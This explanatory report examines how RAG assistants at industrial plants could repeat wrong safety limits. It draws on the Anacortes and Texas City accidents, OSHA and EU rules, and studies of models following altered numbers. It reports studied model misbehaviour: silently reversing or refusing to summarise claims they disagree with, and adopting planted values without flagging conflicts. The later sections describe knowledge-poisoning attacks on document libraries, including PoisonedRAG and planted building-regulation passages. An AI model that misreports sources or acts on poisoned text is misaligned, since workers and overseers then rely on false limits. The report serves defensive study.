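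API also said that the industry keeps a margin of 50 °F below the curves. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* that the standard does not state this figure and that a design margin applies only to new equipment, while old equipment is at greater risk. The Board's main objection was that the new curve still allowed some of the conditions that had damaged the Anacortes exchangers. The Board closed the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action" in July 2016.

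### A genuine document and a correct value

If the refinery had kept RP 941 in a system that detected any change to the file, the edition in force in 2010 would still have passed the check, because it was exactly what API had published. Such a check can catch a plausible edit, such as the change from 8.0 to 9.0 bar in the hypothetical vessel's procedure. But it cannot show whether a weld will crack at a certain temperature, so it would miss an unsafe limit that was unaltered, approved and correctly quoted.

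Checking a second document helps only if it could be right when the first is wrong. API's guide to planning inspections, RP 581, rated exchangers B and E as having "low susceptibility" to hydrogen attack when engineers entered the design figures. But RP 581 refers users to RP 941 for guidance on hydrogen attack (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2016), so the two standards are not independent. The refinery's corrosion reviews relied on the same curve and repeated the same mistake about the stainless lining. Less than six weeks before the accident, a team analyzing the unit's hazards worked from a standing assumption that its materials had been "correctly selected according to Shell design standards".

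Someone who counted these documents would have found wide agreement that the exchangers were safe. A thermometer between the exchangers would have provided an independent measurement of the temperature, and a fabrication drawing could have shown where the lining ended. Only examining the steel could have shown whether the curve was correct for these welds.

### What an assistant could have reported

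Suppose an engineer in 2009 had asked a present-day RAG assistant whether high-temperature hydrogen attack (HTHA) threatened exchanger E. The search would probably have found the line "there is no concern about HTHA in these" in the 2008 review. The assistant could then have answered no, with a correct quotation and a working link. Without the search, it would probably not have warned the engineer either, because a model trained on the industry's literature would have learned the same curve.

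In a better answer, the assistant would have explained that the curve came from past failures, that the 500 °F and 240 psia were not measurements from the exchanger, and that no thermometer could confirm the temperature. It could also have given the margin between those figures and the curve, and noted that an earlier review had used 450 psia. If its library included the thickness records, it could have found the nine readings that were 18 to 61 °F above the design temperature. The Board did not trust those readings because nobody knew whether the technicians had calibrated them, but they were a good reason to install a thermometer.

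The assistant would have had more trouble judging the curve itself. API's technical report of 2008 warned that a simple boundary between safe and unsafe conditions "should not be expected", but it also found "scant evidence" that the carbon-steel curve was set too high. A search that fetched only one of these passages would have misled the engineer. The report also warned that attack was most likely near the curve in highly stressed steel with little heat treatment, which fits exchanger E's welds. This warning would have justified an inspection, although the assistant could not have known of failures that companies had yet to report.

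An engineer who asks about the 2016 edition has a similar problem. The assistant can quote the new curve accurately and cite the right edition, but unless its library also includes the Board's safety alert, it may not mention that accident investigators consider the curve unsafe.

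## Texas City, 2005, and the rules for changing a procedure

The Anacortes refinery relied on a published limit that nobody had altered. To change one of its own limits, such as the 8.0 bar in the hypothetical vessel's procedure, a US plant must follow steps set out in the process safety management rule (29 CFR 1910.119), which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was subject to this rule on 23 March 2005, when an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 while workers were starting up a unit. Managers had certified the unit's startup procedure as up to date every year.

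### What the rule requires for a safety value

The rule covers plants that hold more than set amounts of dangerous chemicals, including most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. It does not cover oil and gas well drilling. The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires the employer to keep a written record of safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. The record must also describe what could happen outside those limits and the design of the relief system.

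Operating procedures must be consistent with this record. They must cover the operating limits, the consequences of exceeding them, and the steps to prevent or correct a deviation. The employer must review the procedures often enough that they reflect current practice, and must certify every year that they are "current and accurate".

The rule also requires management of change. Before a plant changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it has to address five points. An engineer who wanted to raise the vessel's limit from 8.0 to 9.0 bar would need answers like these:

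| Point in the rule | What the engineer would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why a margin of 1 bar is enough for gauge errors, pressure swings and the operator's response time, when the original calculation allowed 2 |
| Effect on safety and health | What happens when a smaller surge opens the relief valve, and where the gas goes |
| Changes to procedures | The new limit, and what to do about an alarm that sounds at 8.5 bar |
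| Time period | Whether the change is permanent or for one production run |
| Authorization | Who has to approve it |

If the plant approves the change, it must train the affected workers before they run the process at the new limit. It must also update the procedure and the record of safe limits. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which still meets the design specification, such as a new valve of the same type and setting.

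An approved change from 8.0 to 9.0 bar therefore appears in several documents. If someone edits only the procedure, the record of safe limits will still contain 8.0, and an assistant that searches both could report the conflict. But if a clerk later "corrects" the record by copying from the procedure, both will contain 9.0.

The rule does not set the size of any margin, so a poor calculation can satisfy all five points. An accidental edit bypasses them altogether, because someone who mistypes a number does not know they have made a change. The plant might still catch the error in the yearly certification, the compliance audit every three years, or the hazard analysis that it must renew every five years, but only if someone compares the 9.0 with something other than the procedure.

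### Filling a tower beyond the range of its gauge

The Texas City accident began in a distillation tower 170 feet (52 m) tall, which separated a mixture of hydrocarbons called raffinate into light and heavy parts. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the startup procedure called for operators to fill the tower until its level gauge read 50%. The gauge covered only a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet of the tower, so its readings corresponded to these heights:

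height in feet = 4 + 5 × reading

A reading of 50% meant 6.5 feet, and 100% meant 9 feet. Once the liquid rose above 9 feet, operators had no easy way to tell how much the tower held.

They often let it rise further. The Board examined computer records of 19 startups between April 2000 and the day of the accident. In 15 of them, the liquid went above the gauge's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The level swung up and down during startup, and if the bottom of the tower ran dry, the furnace that heated the liquid could suffer serious damage. The operators therefore kept the level high and often worked the outlet valve by hand, although the procedure called for automatic control. Over the 19 startups, the high-level alarm went off 65 times and the low-level alarm nine times. BP had not trained the operators in the dangers of overfilling.

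On the night before the explosion, an operator filled the tower until the gauge read 99%. The day shift then resumed pumping with the outlet valve closed, after a misunderstanding about where the liquid should go. For more than three hours, liquid entered the tower and none left. The gauge showed a falling level throughout:

| Time | Height shown by the gauge | Actual height |
|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
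| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The gauge worked by buoyancy. Once the liquid had covered it completely, its reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the furnace heated the liquid. The Board found that technicians had calibrated the gauge for the wrong density, probably because its data sheet was out of date. A wrong number in a document therefore contributed to this accident, although it was not in the operating procedure. A data sheet can serve as an independent record, but this one also needed to be checked.

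Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid overflowed into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down to the relief valves, 148 feet below. Its weight raised the pressure there from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and the valves opened. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers close by.

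The Board found many other causes. A backup alarm failed, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read. The operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. No automatic system cut off the flow into the tower when the level was too high.

### Why yearly certification did not reveal the problem

BP argued afterwards that the explosion would not have happened if the crew had followed the procedure. This is probably true, because the procedure required operators to open the valve that sent liquid to storage. But the Board found that managers had not treated the procedure as binding. BP's policy required a formal review before anyone revised a startup procedure, yet managers let operators and supervisors add, edit and remove steps without one, or write "N/A" beside a step and carry on another way. The procedure was described in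 its own text as a "guide". It had no instructions for stopping a startup halfway and handing it to another crew, which happened that morning.

The clearest failure was in the duty to keep procedures in line with current practice. For five years, crews had usually filled the tower beyond the gauge's range, while managers certified a procedure that called for 50%. A review should have decided whether to change the practice or the procedure.

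Nobody could have discovered this by reading the procedure. The document was consistent with its certificate, and the evidence against both was in the control system's records of past startups. Managers had access to those records, but engineers and supervisors told investigators that they did not know about the departures from the procedure. In 2001, auditors found that some procedures at the refinery were out of date and recommended a full check in every unit. Such audits lasted a week, covered only a sample of units and focused on management systems, with little checking of what workers did. OSHA had inspected the refinery several times, mainly after deaths, but had not prioritized planned process safety inspections there. After the explosion, it found 301 willful violations, for which BP paid a fine of $21 million.

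BP also had a computer program meant to report when a unit went outside its limits, but nobody had activated the feature that would have sent these reports to managers. Even with that feature on, the program would have missed the high levels, because BP had never set an upper limit for the liquid in this tower. The Board considered the missing limit a violation of the OSHA rule. The rule gives temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions as examples of limits, but its phrase "such items as" allows others.

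If an operator had asked a present-day RAG assistant how far to fill the tower, it would have answered 50%, which would have been good advice. If he had asked for the highest safe level, the assistant would have found no limit. It also could not have given him the backup alarm's setting, because BP had left that out of the procedure, the control data and the training materials.

An assistant with access to the startup records could easily have compared the 50% in the procedure with the highest reading in each startup. The comparison would have given managers a reason to withhold their certification, though they would still have had to act on it.

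### A pressure limit two years out of date

One safety value in BP's documents was wrong. In 2003 the refinery lowered the tower's maximum pressure to 40 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) and set the three relief valves to open at 40, 41 and 42 psig instead of 70. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the document listing safe operating limits still gave 70 psig on the day of the accident.

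This closely resembles the 9.0 bar in the vessel's procedure, since the figure looks normal but is too high for the equipment. The number became wrong without anyone editing it, because the equipment changed and the plant did not update the document. The OSHA rule requires a plant to update its recorded limits when a change affects them.

During the accident the pressure peaked at about 63 psig. All three relief valves opened, even though the pressure never exceeded the limit in BP's document. The Board's explanation of the accident does not depend on the outdated figure, because the crew was already trying to bring the pressure down. In another situation, an operator might have asked an assistant how much pressure the tower could take, and it would have answered 70 psig, with a link to an official BP document.

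Comparing this answer with the settings of the tower's relief valves would have exposed the error, but only if the assistant had found the right valves. A nearby drum in the same process had its own relief valve, which opened at 70 psig. A search for "relief valve" and "raffinate" might have returned that figure, which would have seemed to confirm the wrong limit.

### Does repeating a limit count as a safety decision?

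The OSHA rule dates from 1992 and does not mention AI. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance warns that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. BP was among the companies that contributed to the guidance, which is voluntary.

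Whether the warning applies to an assistant that answers "8.0 bar" depends on what counts as making a decision. On a narrow reading, the assistant decides nothing, because an engineer chose the limit, a manager approved it, and the worker decides what to do with the pressure controller. Other parts of the guidance support this reading, since they describe language models as useful for improving human decisions and assign responsibility for safety to humans.

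On a broader reading, the assistant does make a decision, because it selects which passage, revision and piece of equipment to base its answer on. If one document gives 8.0 and another gives 9.0, the worker may see only the figure the assistant selected. CISA and its partners' reason for the warning also supports this reading. They are concerned that a model can make up a plausible answer and so give operators wrong information. They list unsafe operating conditions and damaged equipment among the possible results. A worker who sets the controller to 9.0 is in the same danger whether the model decided on the figure or only repeated it.

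The narrow reading fits the words "make safety decisions" better, and a ban on repeating any limit would rule out most uses of an assistant for procedures. But the narrow reading is hard to defend when the sources conflict or the worker doesn't say which vessel they mean, because the assistant then has to make a judgment that an engineer would normally make. The assistant could show the worker both figures and refer the question to whoever is responsible for the limit.

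Neither reading fully addresses a plausible edit. The guidance bases the warning on the risk that a model will invent an answer, but a model that repeats an altered 9.0 has not invented anything. A separate entry covers attackers who manipulate an AI system's data to produce wrong results. This would include deliberate edits to a manual, but not a typing error or a limit that BP forgot to update.

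### European and American rules in 2026

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act includes in this class systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The duties of providers of high-risk systems include managing risks, keeping logs and making human oversight possible.

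An assistant at a power station could come under this heading, but one at a refinery or chemical plant probably would not, because the list does not include making fuel or chemicals. The power station's owner could still argue that the assistant performs no safety function, since the alarms and relief valves work without it. The Act's introductory text supports that argument by describing systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as water pressure monitors. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, and a wrong pressure limit can do that.

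These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and also clarified the Act's scope in several places, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). A company that classified its assistant under the 2024 wording should therefore check that classification against the amended text.

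OSHA had planned to revise the U.S. process safety rule but has since moved the project to its list of long-term actions, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda*. A revision is therefore unlikely soon.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a related rule, the Risk Management Program, which also protects people outside the plant. In February 2026 it proposed to loosen this rule and bring it closer to OSHA's, partly by canceling several requirements it had added in 2024. EPA (2026) said that some requirements duplicate OSHA's and that others lack data showing that they reduce accidental releases. The law firm Spencer Fane expected a final version later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). If the agency adopts the proposal, plants will depend even more on OSHA's rule for controlling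 changes to their limits.

### Indexing and redrafting a manual

When a plant adds a manual to an assistant's index, the manual's text does not change. On a literal reading of the OSHA rule, the procedure has not changed either, so the plant does not need to review anything.

The instructions that reach the worker may still change. The vessel's procedure has to explain what can happen above 8.0 bar and how to bring the pressure back down, but an assistant may give only the number. The indexing program may separate a figure from the heading that shows which vessel it belongs to, or keep an old revision beside the new one. The rule's requirement for updates after a change refers to operating "practices" as well as procedures, which suggests that the way people work matters too. Asking an assistant instead of opening the manual is a new way of working.

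It seems better to review the assistant as a change before anyone uses it to look up safety values. CISA likewise advises testing AI for its effects on safety, like any other new system in the plant. The same review could approve a routine for adding manuals, covering who may add one, how to remove the old revision from the index, and which test questions to ask afterwards. Each new manual would then need only that routine, but a file from outside the plant's document control, such as a shift crew's own copy of a procedure, should need a separate review.

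Redrafting is a simpler case because it changes the text of the procedure. Language models introduce errors when they edit documents, so someone has to compare every limit and step with the approved version before a manager can know that a shorter or better formatted version is a replacement in kind, with the same content in new words. The exception for replacements in kind would therefore save little work, because this comparison is most of the work it was meant to avoid.

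A full hazard study for every reformatted page would be excessive, and staff would soon look for ways around it, as they did at Texas City. BP's policy there allowed a short checklist for minor changes and reserved the full study for major ones. For a redraft that should change only the wording, a reviewer could list every number, unit and warning in the old and new versions and approve the new one only if the lists match. If 8.0 has become 9.0, the redraft is a proposal to raise the limit and needs a technical basis, as any other such proposal would.

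## ClashEval: what models do when a number in the document has been altered

An assistant usually receives only the new version of a procedure, so it can't compare versions to see that 8.0 has become 9.0. It can still notice the change if 9.0 conflicts with the answer it would have given without the document. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often a model keeps its own answer in such a conflict. They gave six language models documents in which they had changed the answer to a question, often by multiplying it by a set factor. Even when the models had known the right answer beforehand, three of the six repeated the wrong one more than half the time.

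### How the experiment worked

ClashEval has 1,294 questions on six subjects. The 249 questions about drug doses are the most similar to questions about safety values in a manual. One is about the largest daily dose, in milligrams, of a drug for an overactive bladder. These questions are based on UpToDate, a reference website for clinicians. The other questions cover news reports, Olympic records, years, names and places.

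In ClashEval, researchers first asked each model to answer without a document, to get its prior answer. They then changed the correct answer in the source text and asked again. For doses, news and records, they multiplied the correct number by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10. They moved years by up to a century and replaced names with others that ranged from slightly different to absurd. They also gave the models unaltered documents to see whether they would give up a wrong prior answer.

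The test itself contains some errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions from the source pages, and one example in the paper gives the Olympic record for 10,000 meters of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any single question.

### How often the models followed the document

The first three columns of numbers cover cases where the model's prior answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column covers the reverse.

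| Model | Followed the wrong document | Kept its correct prior answer | Gave another answer | Kept a wrong prior answer despite a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
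| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o led a popular chatbot ranking at the time, yet it replaced correct answers with wrong ones almost twice as often as Claude Opus did. Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus, but they calculated it differently, so it is not comparable with the 31.3% in the table.

ClashEval's rates show what happens once a wrong number has reached the model, whether an attacker planted it or it came from an outdated revision. The researchers put far more errors into the documents than a normal collection would contain, so the rates do not show how often an assistant gives wrong answers in daily use.

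### Why GPT-4o accepted 45 mg and rejected 300

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. According to the source text, the answer was 30 mg. Without the text, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. With different versions of the text, it answered as follows:

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
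| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o correctly rejected 300 mg but then answered 20 mg, which was also wrong. It could tell that a number was improbable without knowing the correct one. GPT-4o accepted 45 mg because it was close enough to an ordinary dose, although it was 50% above the correct maximum of 30 mg.

Across the whole test, models followed an altered number less often the further it was from the correct one. Individual cases did not always fit this trend. GPT-4o rejected 12 mg, a little over half its prior answer, but accepted 45 mg, more than twice its prior answer. For changes of the same size, Claude Opus followed the document 30% less often than GPT-4o.

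ClashEval also measured each model's confidence in its prior answer by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model writes. When confidence was 10 percentage points higher, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

ClashEval tests a simple correction that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, after adjusting for the fact that a document nearly always raises confidence. The correction keeps the answer with the higher adjusted score. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but when the document was right, the model kept its own wrong answer about four times as often as before.

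Models also followed the document more when the prompt told them to adhere strictly to it than when it invited them to use their own judgment. A plant has good reason to choose the strict wording, because it discourages the model from making up limits, but it also makes the model more likely to pass on an altered one. Some technical methods have the same drawback. *AdaCAD*, for example, gives the supplied text more weight when it conflicts with the model's knowledge. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested this method with wrong texts on questions the model could answer correctly on its own. The model using it gave wrong answers for 70% of the texts, compared with 20% for the same kind of model without it.

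### What this means for the pressure vessel

Changing the vessel's limit from 8.0 to 9.0 bar multiplies it by 1.125, while the smallest increase in ClashEval was a factor of 1.2. If the trend continues below the tested range, models would follow a change this small more often than any increase Wu and colleagues tried.

The factor is also a poor measure of danger. The vessel's relief valve opens at 10 bar, so the share of the safety margin that remains after a change is:

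(10 − 8.0 × factor) / (10 − 8.0)

Raising the limit by a factor of 1.125 leaves half the margin. A factor of 1.2 raises the limit to 9.6 bar and leaves a fifth of the margin, and a factor of 1.25 leaves none. ClashEval tests only one increase below 1.25, the range where the margin shrinks but does not disappear. A model is most likely to reject a number that is far from the usual ones, but on this vessel a much smaller change is already dangerous.

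A more basic difficulty is that the model has no prior answer for this vessel, whose limit comes from one engineer's calculation. The rates in the table's first three columns do not apply, because they come from questions the model could already answer. The confidence-based correction does not help either, because it requires a prior answer for comparison.

ClashEval's news questions are a closer match for questions about a plant's own limits, because a model has to depend almost entirely on the text it receives to answer either kind. GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of the news questions correctly without a document and 97.1% with a correct one.

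General knowledge still helps a model catch gross errors. Knowledge of what such vessels are for might lead it to flag a limit of 80 bar. It would be less likely to flag the outdated 70 psig in BP's documents at Texas City, although the correct figure was 40 psig. The figure of 16 kg of uranium at Tokaimura might not look odd either, because it was the genuine limit for the material the plant usually handled.

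Retrieving more text may help. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, GPT-4o followed the wrong document in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%. However, both models tested this way also used correct documents less often. For Claude Opus, the rate fell from 90.1% to 77.8%. For the vessel, the most useful addition would be the passage that gives the alarm setting, because the altered limit exceeds it.

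### When the document is right and the model changes it

A model can also make the opposite mistake and replace a correct number in the document with its own. In ClashEval, this happened in 4 to 7% of cases where only the document was right. A plant may have good reasons for an unusual limit. If an assistant treated BP's lowered limit of 40 psig at Texas City as a mistake and answered with a more common figure, it would reintroduce the kind of danger the change was meant to remove.

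Sometimes a model's answer matches neither the document nor its own prior answer. In a ClashEval question about when a US congressman became chairman of a committee, GPT-4o's prior answer was 1975, the altered document gave 1987, and the model answered 1977. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) found a similar compromise in eight models that estimate physical quantities from video. When the researchers made the supplied measurement ten times larger, a typical model's answer became only about five times larger. If an assistant compromised in this way between a manual's limit and a typical one, the worker would get a limit that nobody had approved.

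In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how often models change what a document says without telling the reader. They wrote pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim the models agreed with and the other made the opposite claim. The models only had to summarize them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized about 99% of the documents that made claims the models agreed with, but only 66.7% of those that made the opposite claims.

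Models differed in what they did instead. On safety-related topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents it disagreed with and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases. Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 6.2% of cases before a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, and in 46.9% after it.

On subjects where models held no firm belief, nearly all the summaries were faithful. Silent correction is therefore unlikely for a limit found only in one plant's files, but it is a greater risk for widely published values, such as the concentration at which a common gas can explode.

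Correcting a number silently is dangerous even if the new number is right. The worker does not learn that the manual and the answer disagree, so nobody corrects the manual, and the next person who reads it on paper gets the wrong value. The new number can also be wrong, as in the olanzapine example, where the model replaced one wrong dose with another.

### Tests on newer models

Developers have since replaced all six models in ClashEval. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested newer models on the same central question, using 3,629 questions about news events. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, gave the false answer from an altered passage in 42.7% of cases when the event took place before its training data ended. For later events, which it mostly knew nothing about, it gave the false answer in 92.0% of cases.

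The second figure, 92.0%, is the better guide to a plant's own limits. On the later events, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer for 86.9% of the true passages. It followed false passages about as often as true ones because it had little basis for telling them apart. But most of the false passages were invented news stories, and only 2.3% came from changing a number, so the 92.0% doesn't measure how often the model follows altered limits.

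Telling a model to check the passage did not reliably help. One prompt asked models to verify that the passage was trustworthy, but also to give it priority when answering. This prompt raised the rate at which GPT-5.1 adopted false answers about earlier events from 42.7% to 74.8%, mainly because the model gave up answers it had previously got right. For later events, the prompt made almost no difference, and the rate stayed above 91%.

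A different prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge first. This restored nearly all the correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost, but the effect was much smaller where the model had little knowledge to trust. When Lai and Huang tested the prompt on later events with another OpenAI model, o4-mini, the model still adopted 75.2% of the false answers, compared with 82.3% under the ordinary prompt.

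Commercial chat assistants also repeat wrong numbers. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tested them with files that display one number but store another. In one example, a reader sees a budget total of $1,000, but the text-extraction software gives the model 1,000,000. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot all used the extracted number without noting a discrepancy in at least nine of ten trials, as did three of four coding agents. A model's training cannot supply the correct total for a particular company's budget, or the limit for a particular vessel.

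A model can follow the document or its own knowledge without warning the worker that the two conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all of them could reliably answer. In a multiple-choice test, only about a third of the responses mentioned that the supplied document conflicted with what the model knew. Most often, the model followed the document without mentioning the conflict, which the researchers call silent adoption.

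When Luo and colleagues asked models to use the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible. In their reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models also noted conflicts that they left out of their answers. Many chat programs hide the reasoning, so a worker might never see the warning. However, the study excluded questions whose wrong answer was only a numerical error, and the models had prior knowledge of every subject, so the results provide little evidence of how often a model would question 9.0 bar.

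### Comparing two numbers

An assistant does not need to know the right limit if it has an independent record to compare with the manual. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested this easier task by altering numbers in true statements and asking models to judge each statement against correct evidence. GPT-5 recognized 89.2% of the statements as false when a random number of the same length replaced the original. It recognized only 33.3% when a minus sign was added before a percentage, and 19.7% when "#" symbols masked the number.

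Newer models made similar mistakes. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), GPT-5.4 Pro caught 90.1% of the random replacements, 39.2% of the negative numbers and 17.0% of the hidden numbers. The last figure is low partly because models had to call each statement true or false, and a statement with a hidden number is neither. The minus signs matter more to a plant, because a minimum temperature of −20 °C is very different from one of 20 °C.

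GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected about 22% of the unaltered true statements. Workers would soon stop reading warnings from a checker that questioned correct limits that often. However, the test used long news and fact-checking texts as evidence, and a relief-valve data sheet is usually shorter and clearer.

Small changes were somewhat harder to detect. In the study, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged 90.1% of altered statements correctly when the number had changed by between 10 and 25%, the range that includes the vessel's 12.5%. It judged 96.7% correctly when the number had changed by more than 100%. These averages include many statements that were false even before the alteration, which are easier to judge, so the rate is probably lower for a correct limit that someone has changed.

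Extra training on altered numbers raised the same model's accuracy at catching them to well above 90%, but made it worse at judging whether one number was above another. In a second test, the retrained model accepted $24.9 million as evidence that a film had "grossed more than $25 million", because it had learned to check only whether the two numbers were close. Each pair in this test combined one statement with two versions of the evidence, and the model judged both versions correctly in 54.5% of pairs, down from 84.3% before the extra training. Also training the model on examples of this second kind solved the problem. This matters because most safety values are upper or lower bounds, so a pressure of 8.1 bar is too high for a limit of 8.0 bar even though the two numbers are close.

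None of these experiments used operating limits from an industrial manual. Aarnes and Setty caution that their results may not hold for tables or unit conversions, which are both common in manuals. A plant could test this on a copy of its own procedures by changing some limits by 5 to 25% and asking its assistant about them with and without the relief-valve data sheets. It would also need to ask about unchanged limits, because an assistant that questions every number would catch all the errors but wouldn't help anyone tell them from correct values.

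## Deliberately altered documents in an assistant's library

ClashEval gave each altered document directly to the model. For a plant's assistant to give a wrong limit, an attacker must get the false text into the document library, the search program must fetch it, and the model must base its answer on it. Yingyan He's *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested all three steps on British building regulations, which set safety values such as the width of an escape stair. With five false passages in the library for each question, the assistant replaced the correct value with the attacker's on 33 of 150 questions.

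### How knowledge poisoning developed

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that commands hidden in a document could redirect an AI application that retrieved it. PoisonedRAG, an attack released the following year, used false statements instead of commands. Its developers added five texts per question to a collection of millions of documents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one set of questions, the attack produced the developers' chosen wrong answer 97% of the time.

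Later attacks needed only one document per question, or worked without knowing the question in advance. An attacker at a plant can guess that workers will ask about pressure limits, but not how they will word the question. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) tried this on a library of 60 rules for directing military drones and robots. A single added rule reached the model for 17 of 20 commands. They did not measure whether the model acted on the rule.

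Defenders have paid less attention to the library than attackers have. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 works published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly describe attacks, 42 cover attacks that start with the stored documents. Only four of the 56 that mainly describe defenses cover ways to protect those documents or trace a wrong answer back to them. Most of the others describe defenses that act after the search has begun.

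### Adding a document and editing an approved one

The attacker in the building-regulation experiment could add documents but not change existing ones, and most research on knowledge poisoning makes the same assumption. At a plant, different people have these kinds of access. For the hypothetical pressure vessel, whose correct limit is 8.0 bar, the effects would differ too:

| What someone changes | Who could do it | What the assistant can find |
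|---|---|---|
| Adds a file to a folder that the assistant searches | A shift crew, a contractor, an equipment supplier, or anyone whose reports the indexing program collects | Both 8.0 and 9.0 |
| Edits the approved procedure | Its owner, document control staff, an administrator of the document system, or someone with their password | Only 9.0, unless another document gives the limit |
| Edits the text in the search index | Whoever runs the assistant, including an outside supplier | 9.0, although the linked page still shows 8.0 |

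Adding a file is usually the easiest way to tamper with an assistant's library. In *TriFleetRCA*, a study of an assistant that diagnoses faults in computer systems, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) list several ways to change the repair instructions the assistant reads. Without access to the AI, people can edit a shared wiki, contribute to a document repository, or write a repair ticket that software indexes automatically.

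However, adding a file leaves the approved procedure in the library, where the assistant can still find it. When the building-regulation library held five planted passages per question, a typical answer also cited about seven genuine ones. If someone edits the procedure instead, the library may no longer contain the correct value. The success rates for added documents therefore probably understate the danger of an edit.

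An edit to a controlled document leaves more evidence, because the plant should have an earlier revision and an approval record to compare it with. This evidence is less useful if the document's owner hides the altered value in a routine revision and the approvers sign it.

### False building regulations

The assistant in the experiment was LightRAG, an open-source program that searches passages and also builds a knowledge graph. This is a map of the things that documents mention and how they relate, with short descriptions that a language model writes from the documents. Yingyan He used three collections:

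| Collection | Passages | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 large volumes of official guidance | 850 | All attacks and defenses |
| 70 separate documents, including amendments | 2,637 | False amendments and questions about versions |
| 192 documents | 5,372 | Questions about versions |

Of the 150 questions, 93 concerned life safety. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and none of the correct ones, and was not a refusal. The assistant answered each question three times, and the 33 successes are the questions where the attack worked at least twice.

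The most effective of the measured attacks added passages that looked like provisions of the regulations and contained a false value. Averaged over all the answers, the results were:

| False passages per question | Attacker's value replaced the correct one | Correct value missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 37% |
| 3 | 16% | 48% |
| 5 | 24% | 61% |

Without an attack, only 6 of 444 answers contained none of the correct values. Adding more false passages helped the attack by increasing their share of the references in an answer from about 22% to 42%. It did not make retrieval more likely, because the search found the false passage every time even when there was only one.

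The same question could get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on another. With five false passages, the attack worked on 19 questions in all three attempts and on another 38 in only one or two. A plant that tests its assistant by asking about each limit once could therefore miss an altered value.

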